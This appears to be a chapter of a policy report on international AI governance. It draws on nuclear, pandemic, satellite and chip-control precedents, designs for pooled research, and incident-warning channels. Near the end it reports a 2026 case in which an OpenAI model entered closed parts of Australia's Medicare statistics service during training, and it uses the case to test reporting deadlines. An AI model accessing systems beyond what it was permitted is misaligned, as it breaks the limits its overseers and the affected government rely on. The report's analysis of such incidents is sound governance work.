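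Iran lost the benefits of its nuclear agreement while inspectors were still reporting that it complied. Under the 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, arguing that the limits were temporary and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. After it was attacked in 2025, it stopped giving inspectors the access they needed. Other governments may conclude that they should not accept strict limits in return for a benefit that one election in another country can end.

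Even so, almost every state has joined the NPT, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bargain, because many states also relied on American protection or had no need for a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. If he is right, judging sanctions only by the cases in which governments imposed them understates their effect, because the threat had already failed in most of those cases.

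### Sharing pathogens in return for vaccines

When a dangerous virus appears in a poorer country, laboratories in richer countries often need samples and genetic data from there to make vaccines, which the poorer country may be unable to afford. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from one of its strains.

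In 2011, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses through a network of laboratories, and companies that use the network together contribute $28 million a year. Before any pandemic, vaccine makers also sign contracts that promise the WHO part of their production, usually about a tenth. Signing in advance matters because a company that already has the virus has little reason to share its vaccine. The framework covers only influenza, and no flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts.

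The same problem arose with COVID-19. South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa, where most people were still unvaccinated. A government that expects such bans has a reason to delay its next warning.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. But the negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted it. The agreement needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

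Deol, Hannon and colleagues expected the annex in May 2026 (*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, 2025), but the members missed that date. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects had warned of the risks of delay. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that countries were still discussing what a government must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential.

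In November, Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the leadership of the talks. After two weeks of negotiation that month, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target for finalizing the annex is the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

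The choice of databases affects benefit-sharing because vaccine makers can now work from a genetic sequence without receiving a sample. If anyone can download the sequence anonymously, a company can use it without promising anything in return. Many scientists want open databases because they speed up research, while many developing countries want users to register and accept the terms. Open-weight models raise the same conflict between openness and benefit-sharing.

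The agreement has few penalties to compensate for this. Deol and colleagues report that negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text and required only periodic reports. The United States, home to some of the most important vaccine makers, has also left the WHO, so the agreement cannot require it to make its companies take part. Those companies might still volunteer if that were the only way to get samples quickly.

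### What an AI agreement could offer

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, and includes incentives for participation among its lessons for AI. Supplier countries could offer chips, access to models or money. These incentives differ mainly in whether the supplier can withdraw them when a recipient breaks the rules.

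| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | No, although they become outdated | The recipient uses them for forbidden training |
| Rented computing power abroad | Yes | The recipient depends on the supplier |
| Access to a closed model | Yes | The recipient uses its answers to train a rival model |
| Model weights | No | Copies reach countries outside the agreement |
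| A share of revenue | Only future payments | There may be little revenue to share |

Suppliers could not easily take back nuclear reactors, just as they cannot easily take back exported chips. Access to a closed model is more like the seal catch, because the benefit is continuous and stops when cooperation stops. Recipients will also see this as a danger. Companies that lost access to Anthropic's models after American government directives know that a supplier can cut off customers for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An agreement could reduce this fear by letting a body that includes recipient countries decide when to suspend access, and by guaranteeing service for a fixed period.

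Offers of computing power should appeal to most of the world, since few countries have public cloud centres with AI chips. Access to the best models is a weaker incentive, because a government that can download a model only a few months behind them will not accept many rules in return for a better one. Computing power, training for local experts and models adapted to local languages would probably keep their value longer.

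Money is easier to divide than technology, and money alone can't be used to train a dangerous model. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the industry earned $500 billion a year and shared 1 per cent, it would distribute $5 billion each year, roughly what rich countries have paid into the Multilateral Fund in its entire history. But most countries can't train a frontier model, so paying them to refrain would achieve little. The money would do more good if it paid for something members need from these countries, such as a register of imported chips or inspections of data centres built on their territory.

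### What chip controls have done so far

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that the rules still allowed, and the government banned those a year later. In 2025 the government stopped sales of a still weaker chip, the H20, then permitted them in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

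The controls have probably made computing power much scarcer in China. By the UN panel's figures, China has a fifth as much computing power as the United States in the largest known AI clusters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce at most 200,000 that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The controls also covered the machines China would have needed to catch up faster.

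The size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and in 2025 its government began to discourage companies from buying even the Nvidia chips they were allowed to have. Smuggling also reduced the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries.

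Export controls have affected China's models less than its chips. Its best open models are only months behind the leading American ones, partly because its developers have learned to use computing power efficiently and perhaps also because of distillation. The controls may matter more in future if progress increasingly depends on running many AI agents, each of which needs computing power.

### Whether penalties drive rivals away

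Critics argue that chip controls make an agreement with China less likely because they give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave the United States with less to offer or withhold, and because they make American safety proposals look like attempts to preserve a lead. A similar suspicion helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. China has also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that foreign manufacturers need. In the terms of the ten-state game, each side has imposed losses on the other without bringing an agreement closer.

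Supporters of the controls reply that China negotiates more seriously when it has something to gain, and that the controls slow a rival that might otherwise take the lead. They can also point out that cooperation has continued. China signed the Bletchley declaration a year after the controls began, held talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in 2024, and has now agreed to a regular dialogue. This is good evidence that China will talk despite the controls, but weak evidence on whether it would accept limits.

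A country could end the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by cutting its use of CFCs, but China can't end the American chip controls by testing its models or limiting its training runs. A penalty that continues whatever a country does may weaken that country, but gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Frequent changes in American chip policy have probably damaged both, especially since the government began taking a share of the revenue from sales it had described as a danger to national security.

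The United States could encourage China to cooperate by offering to relax the existing controls in stages. For example, if China registered the chips in its largest data centres, the United States could license a fixed number of new chips. If China then admitted inspectors, the United States could license more. Unlike the long wait for North Korea's reactors, small steps would limit what either side lost if the other stopped cooperating.

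Such an offer carries a serious risk, because extra chips would help China catch up, and in the race model a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. The United States could reduce the risk by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, or by licensing only chips whose location and use both sides could check. China might refuse, because it would still depend on an American supplier. But the offer will become less attractive as Chinese chips improve, so the United States has more to gain from making it now than in a few years.

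## Pooling research or placing a technology under international ownership

A country that rents computing power or access to a model depends on its supplier. States can reduce that dependence by owning the technology together. They can run a shared laboratory and publish its results, as European physicists do at CERN. They can own a service jointly and divide control according to use, as they did with the satellite network INTELSAT. Or they can give an international body the sole right to do dangerous work, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. People have proposed all of these for AI, sometimes using the name "CERN for AI" for quite different designs.

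### CERN and open science

After the Second World War, European physicists needed particle accelerators that no single country in Europe could afford. Twelve governments founded CERN in 1954 to build them together. Its 25 members now contribute a total of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year, in proportion to their national incomes. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one representing its government and one its scientists. The council decides by simple majority, and each member has one vote, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Bulgaria.

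CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there. But its openness has political limits. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

States could accept these terms because the research had no direct military use and produced little they could sell, so nobody lost an advantage by publishing it. A country that stayed out could read the results for free, but it had no vote on which machines to build, and its companies won fewer of the contracts to build them. Frontier AI has both military and commercial value, so states would find it much harder to agree on a laboratory that published all its AI research.

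### INTELSAT and weighted votes

Communications satellites were valuable to companies and armies from the start, but governments managed to share them. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded INTELSAT to own a single global network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends INTELSAT's early years as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

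The United States had a long technical lead and could have built the network alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, which was planning a network that would have served mainly rich countries.

INTELSAT's members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60 per cent. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share above half. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European votes as well. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract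 or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

These terms were temporary. The United States got them only two years after passing the law that authorised them, by promising to renegotiate. By 1969 the satellites reached every continent. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes and transferred management of the network from COMSAT, an American company, to INTELSAT itself.

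Members had free access to the inventions and technical data that INTELSAT's work produced, but the United States restricted exports of its other satellite technology. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) allowed officials to refuse exports of satellites, rockets, detailed drawings or production methods if the buyer would use them for a network that conflicted with the single global system. Officials did not have to accept the buyer's account of its plans. The restrictions did not cover ground stations or ordinary scientific papers. The government also encouraged selected allies to use American defence satellites for military communications instead of building their own.

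INTELSAT shows that countries will share a service without sharing everything they need to build it. It is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals, because it never needed the consent of the Soviet Union, whose own network started only in 1971 and never attracted much use. China's best AI models, by contrast, are only months behind the American ones. Forethought also acknowledges that AGI would matter more to armies than satellites did, and that governments have been less involved in developing AGI than they were in developing satellites.

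### The plan to own the atom

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could stop countries from using their own nuclear plants to make bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could supply material for a bomb. The authority would also research atomic explosives so that it learned of new dangers first. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence, with fuel leased from it.

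Oppenheimer's group thought that giving an international authority a monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise. An inspector at a national uranium mine has to find out where the ore is going, but if only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The authority could also choose sites and designs that were easy to check, and its engineers would learn a lot about each country's activities through their ordinary work. It would spread its plants among countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

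Under the plan, the leased fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element so that it could run a reactor but would be hard to use in a bomb. The advisers admitted that a skilled country could undo this. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose *International Control of Powerful Technology* studies the period's lessons for AI, consider the hope placed in denaturing misguided and think people could have seen this at the time. The plan also left open whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

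President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. His June speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The plan would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

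Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of uranium deposits and end with American disarmament. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its entire stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons immediately and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Soviet position later changed slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were criticising its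 absence.

On 31 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. Talks continued until 1949, the year the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb.

### Why the talks failed

The veto drew the most attention but made little practical difference. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even declare war, with or without a veto.

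The order of the steps mattered much more. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium early, while the United States kept its bombs and could still pull out. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. American leaders were also sending most of their soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied both sides, because Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his survival.

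Secrecy made the bargaining worse. An American war plan from January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and leaders who expected such a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people knew enough to challenge him. Two senior science advisers had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer.

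AI poses a similar problem, so a government that negotiates about it needs its own experts with access to the strongest unreleased models.

Support for international control was broad but often cynical. Baruch preferred no agreement to a real compromise. His superior, Secretary of State James Byrnes, had set up the Acheson-Lilienthal committee partly to keep Congress from taking over atomic policy. By mid-1946, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Americans wanted to make sure the Soviet Union got the blame. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe think advocates may need cynical supporters, because they are often powerful. Without them, such a radical plan might never have become American policy, but they abandoned it as soon as relations worsened.

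One way to test whether a proposal is sincere is to ask what its sponsors would do if the other side accepted. A sincere government will have planned the first inspections and will know which of its own activities it would stop. A proposal for an AI project that specifies only what rivals must give up would fail this test.

### Whether any version could have worked

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. In his 1996 essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, James Chace argues that the two powers might well have reached an agreement if the United States had followed Acheson and Stimson, the secretary of war. In September 1945 Stimson proposed a pact in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use its own bombs.

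Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would not have prevented it. Stimson's proposed pact had no safeguards or penalties, and he explained it so poorly that some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. In August, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build one. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin dying that autumn or the two sides having equal military strength.

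The evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe, though it comes from a single case. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This sounds partly like the coordination game, in which each side refuses because it expects the other to refuse. But Stalin also firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, so an American promise to disarm would probably not have been enough.

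### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The most modest proposal is a laboratory that studies AI safety. Its researchers could produce tests, auditing tools and data that companies may neglect because competitors would benefit too. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British government's AI institute, has argued for an international research institution free of the profit motive. Of the proposals, a safety laboratory is closest to CERN, since members would lose little by publishing most of the results.

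CERN owns its accelerators, but a safety laboratory would have to ask companies for access to their newest models. Chatham House warns that it might fall behind, lose good staff and come under the companies' influence. Its researchers would also be further from the people who build the systems. But research into how models work internally may not require the latest ones, so the laboratory could start with open-weight models. The laboratory would be less useful for studying harms that appear only once people use a system, such as job losses.

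"CERN for AI" can also mean a public computing centre for universities and for countries that lack advanced chips. Such a centre would not need access to anyone's secrets, but its managers would have to review very large training runs, or a member could use it to build a dangerous model.

The most ambitious form of pooled research is a public laboratory that builds frontier models itself. The table compares public facilities with a one-gigawatt private data centre, the scale of the largest sites today. It counts every chip as equal to an H100, so it understates the speed of the newest sites.

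| Facility | Approximate cost | Chips | Time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | £225 million | 5,400 | 18 months |
| JUPITER (Germany and the EU) | €500 million, with running costs | 24,000 | 4 months |
| AI gigafactory (planned by the EU) | €3 billion to €5 billion | 100,000 | 1 month |
| One-gigawatt private data centre | $50 billion to $60 billion | Equivalent of 1 million | 3 days |

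CERN's members would need more than thirty years of contributions to pay for the private site. They would also have to replace its chips every few years, while an accelerator can stay useful for decades. At the same price per chip, a safety laboratory with 10,000 chips would cost about $500 million, a third of what CERN's members pay each year.

Another objection to a public frontier laboratory, besides cost, is that it would add a competitor if private companies stayed in the race. In the race model, an extra competitor usually raises the danger. The laboratory could still reduce other countries' dependence on American and Chinese companies, but it would not slow those companies down.

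### One project and a ban on rivals

A single international project could end the race to develop AGI by forbidding everyone else to build it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit comes from two features: a monopoly on developing AGI, and protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The proposed project would start with a small group of democracies, give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, and ban frontier training outside the project. With no rival close behind, it could take more time over safety.

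This works only if the ban covers everyone who could catch up. A project of democracies has no authority over Chinese developers, so without China it would only put the American side of the race under joint ownership. Including China would solve that problem but bring back the problem from 1946, because each side would have to reveal its work before it could be sure of the other. Forethought suggests giving a few founding members full access to the technology and others more limited access. China may see little reason to accept limited access while it can compete on its own.

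A monopoly on AI would also be harder to police than the one Oppenheimer's group designed. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so an unauthorised mine would have been an obvious violation. Data centres have millions of lawful users, so inspectors who found one would still have to learn what its chips were being used for, unless the project owned every large data centre in the world.

The hopes placed in denatured fuel under the plan also have a parallel in the use of trained refusals to keep AI models safe. A project that published its models' weights could not rely on these refusals, so it would do better to rent out access.

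The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it might control the most capable AI in the world, with no competitor to limit abuse. The harm would depend partly on how long the project stayed ahead. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope, but a ban is meant to stop competitors from catching up.

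Advocates answer that members could require large majorities for important decisions and divide control of the weights and chips between several countries. Dividing physical control is probably the stronger protection, because a government with all the data centres on its territory could seize them and ignore the vote. Several governments acting together could still abuse their power, so courts and the public would also need ways to check what the project was doing.

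A joint project also gives more people access to secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the American bomb project with the British team, passed information to the Soviet Union. To reduce the risk of leaks, the managers could let members use a model but not copy it, and limit each researcher to part of the work. But these measures would make the project less like CERN, and secrecy could hide the project's mistakes from outsiders, as it hid the flaws in Groves's estimates.

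The project would start late, because AI companies already have the models, the staff and the customers. In 1946, by contrast, the American government owned the whole atomic industry, and INTELSAT pre-empted AT&T before anyone had built a commercial satellite network. Buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, but governments could hire them as contractors instead, as COMSAT did with satellite makers. A temporary agreement among a few countries could also save time, but INTELSAT, which began with one, still needed eight years from the first American announcement to global coverage.

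Public salaries are another obstacle. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. That is some $60 million a year, about 4 per cent of what CERN's members contribute annually. A public laboratory can't pay many people that much, but it can offer the freedom to publish and a public purpose. The British institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay. A project with a legal monopoly would find recruiting easier, because no company could offer its researchers the same work.

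### When each design makes sense

A shared laboratory suits expensive research that its members are willing to publish. Much of the research on testing AI models and understanding how they work meets both conditions. Governments could start with about 10,000 chips and invite Chinese scientists to work on open-weight models, which would expose no American secrets. Research on closed models would need laws or contracts that guarantee access, because a company could end a voluntary arrangement whenever the results embarrassed it.

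Joint ownership of a service makes more sense when one country leads and others mainly want to use the technology and can do so without possessing it. An international computing service could follow INTELSAT in allocating votes in proportion to use and fixing a date to renegotiate the rules. Members could require a large majority to cut off a customer, so that no government could do it alone. The United States would give up some control but gain customers and influence, and countries that now have few chips would get a supplier they partly own. The service would become less attractive if American and Chinese companies offered the same thing more cheaply, as happened to INTELSAT when cables and regional satellites began to compete with it.

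A monopoly requires much more. The work must be so dangerous that a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, every country able to do it must take part, inspectors must be able to detect it elsewhere, and the project must be set up so that no member can take it over. The first condition may soon hold for AI, but the others do not hold in December 2026, since China and the United States are only talking and AI chips still lack reliable meters. Governments that want this option later can start now with a register of chips and protected access for outside inspectors, which would both be useful even without a monopoly.

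## Warning other countries of accidents

Inspections and joint ownership can make accidents less likely, but some will still happen, and their effects can reach another country before anyone in that country knows the cause. A country that gets an early warning can protect its people and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. To set up a warning system, governments have to define which events they will report, set a deadline for reporting them, name who receives the report, secure the communication line and agree on what happens next.

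### How three older systems performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature, so trained people were always on duty at both ends.

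The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the area only to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war. War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that Washington and Moscow went on to use the line dozens of times.

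The hotline agreement did not define a reportable event or set a deadline. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war.

A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a scientific rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the crews. Officers brought President Yeltsin his nuclear command briefcase before they knew that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

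When the Chernobyl nuclear accident happened on 26 April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow acknowledged the accident only after Sweden asked about it. On 26 September, members of the IAEA adopted a convention on early notification. Under the convention, a state must report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state can notify other countries directly or through the IAEA, and each state names a contact point that is always available.

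Radioactive releases can still go unreported despite the convention. In the autumn of 2017, European countries again learned of a release from their own instruments, when stations across the continent detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in reactors. No government reported a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so the event may have fallen below the convention's threshold.

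The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members revised in 2005, set the most precise rules. A government has 48 hours to assess a reported outbreak by asking four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government has another 24 hours to notify the WHO. The United States reported two cases of a new flu under these rules on 18 April 2009, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later.

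The regulations worked less well with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice about unexplained pneumonia on a website of the Wuhan health authorities. They asked China for information on 1 January and received it two days later, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that it could have declared one by 22 January, and that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what happened. The delay in the warning probably mattered less than the lack of any required response to it, since a declaration only lets the WHO make recommendations.

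### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China already had two lines for emergencies, a telephone link between their leaders from 1998 and one between their defence ministries from 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that the defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Crisis Group, which works on preventing conflict, thinks part of the problem is that the two countries do not have the same interest in reducing risk.

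In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The alert system under discussion was for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes it in one sentence, as "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology super intelligence. Neither text limits the channel to national security. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China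 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The November talks added little to this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described a direct line for "serious incidents" and said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety but does not mention the direct line. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account includes only a general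 statement about keeping AI under human control.

| | Moscow-Washington line, 1963 | Nuclear convention, 1986 | Health regulations, 2005 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Whatever a leader thinks urgent | A release that may affect safety abroad | Yes to two of four questions | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | None | Immediately | 48 hours to assess, 24 to report | None announced |
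| Recipient | The other leader | Affected states or the IAEA | The WHO | Not announced |
| Line | Dedicated and staffed | Contact points, always available | Contact points, always available | "Direct", no details |
| Next step | None | More information and consultation | WHO may declare an emergency | Not announced |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists the same gaps. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

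Better equipment alone would not prevent this, because an attacker can also send a message claiming that the attack was an accident. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would send such a message after 90 per cent of accidents but also after half of attacks, the message raises the probability of an accident only to 64 per cent. If the message had to include records that Chinese engineers could check, and Washington could fake them in only 5 per cent of attacks, the probability would rise to 95 per cent.

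Silence would then be more alarming. With the checkable records, hearing nothing would lower the probability of an accident to about 10 per cent. A government that hasn't heard about its own company's accident could therefore look guilty because it sent no message.

Elmgren and Koh propose that the channel be voluntary, limited to technical facts and run by civilian agencies. They suggest the State Department and CAISI for the United States, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for China. Officials would use the channel routinely between emergencies, as the operators of the 1963 line did. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two governments review each incident together afterwards, which would make false accounts riskier.

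The main obstacle to warning other countries is that a warning can embarrass the sender or reveal what its models can do. For example, a government that had just learned of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would hesitate to describe them to a rival. But both governments also fear accidents and theft by third parties. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This shared fear gives the AI channel a better chance of working than the military lines had.

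### What the Medicare breach tests

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. EconoTimes reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

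The delay was at least 63 days, even if the breach happened on June 30 and the government heard about it on September 1. That is 21 times the 72 hours New York will give developers to report critical safety incidents, and more than four times California's 15-day limit. The comparison is rough because those deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

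The deadlines would probably not have helped Australia anyway. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A breach of a statistics service that injured nobody seems to fall outside it. Even if the breach qualified, the company would report to a Californian state office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government.

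No international duty seems to have applied either. The nuclear convention and the health regulations each cover one kind of danger. The United States and Australia belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members keep contact points available at all hours. The convention allows governments to volunteer information about an offence but does not require them to. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that would oblige states to warn their neighbours of emergencies. The articles cover only physical harm, and states have never turned them into a treaty. The US-China channel did not exist in June, and Australia is not part of it.

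Treaties bind governments, but in this case a private company had the information. An AI warning system therefore needs the developer to tell its own government, and that government to tell the country affected. A workable rule might give the developer 24 hours and the government another 48. It might cover any unauthorised entry by an AI system into a foreign government's computers, even if the entry did no damage. Under that rule, Australia would have heard within three days of OpenAI's discovery.

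Such a rule would produce many minor reports, so governments would have to separate them from urgent alerts. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. That is a sensible threshold for urgent alerts, but the Medicare breach would not meet it. Governments could report the breach through the routine exchanges Elmgren and Koh propose, if countries such as Australia had access to them. Roytburg reports that at the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system. Either could include countries that a bilateral channel leaves out.

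### Whether disasters produce agreements

Governments agreed on rules after Chernobyl, but other disasters led to much less. Many people who work on AI governance expect governments to reach a similar agreement on AI only after a serious accident.

| Shock | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | About 3 years |
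| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
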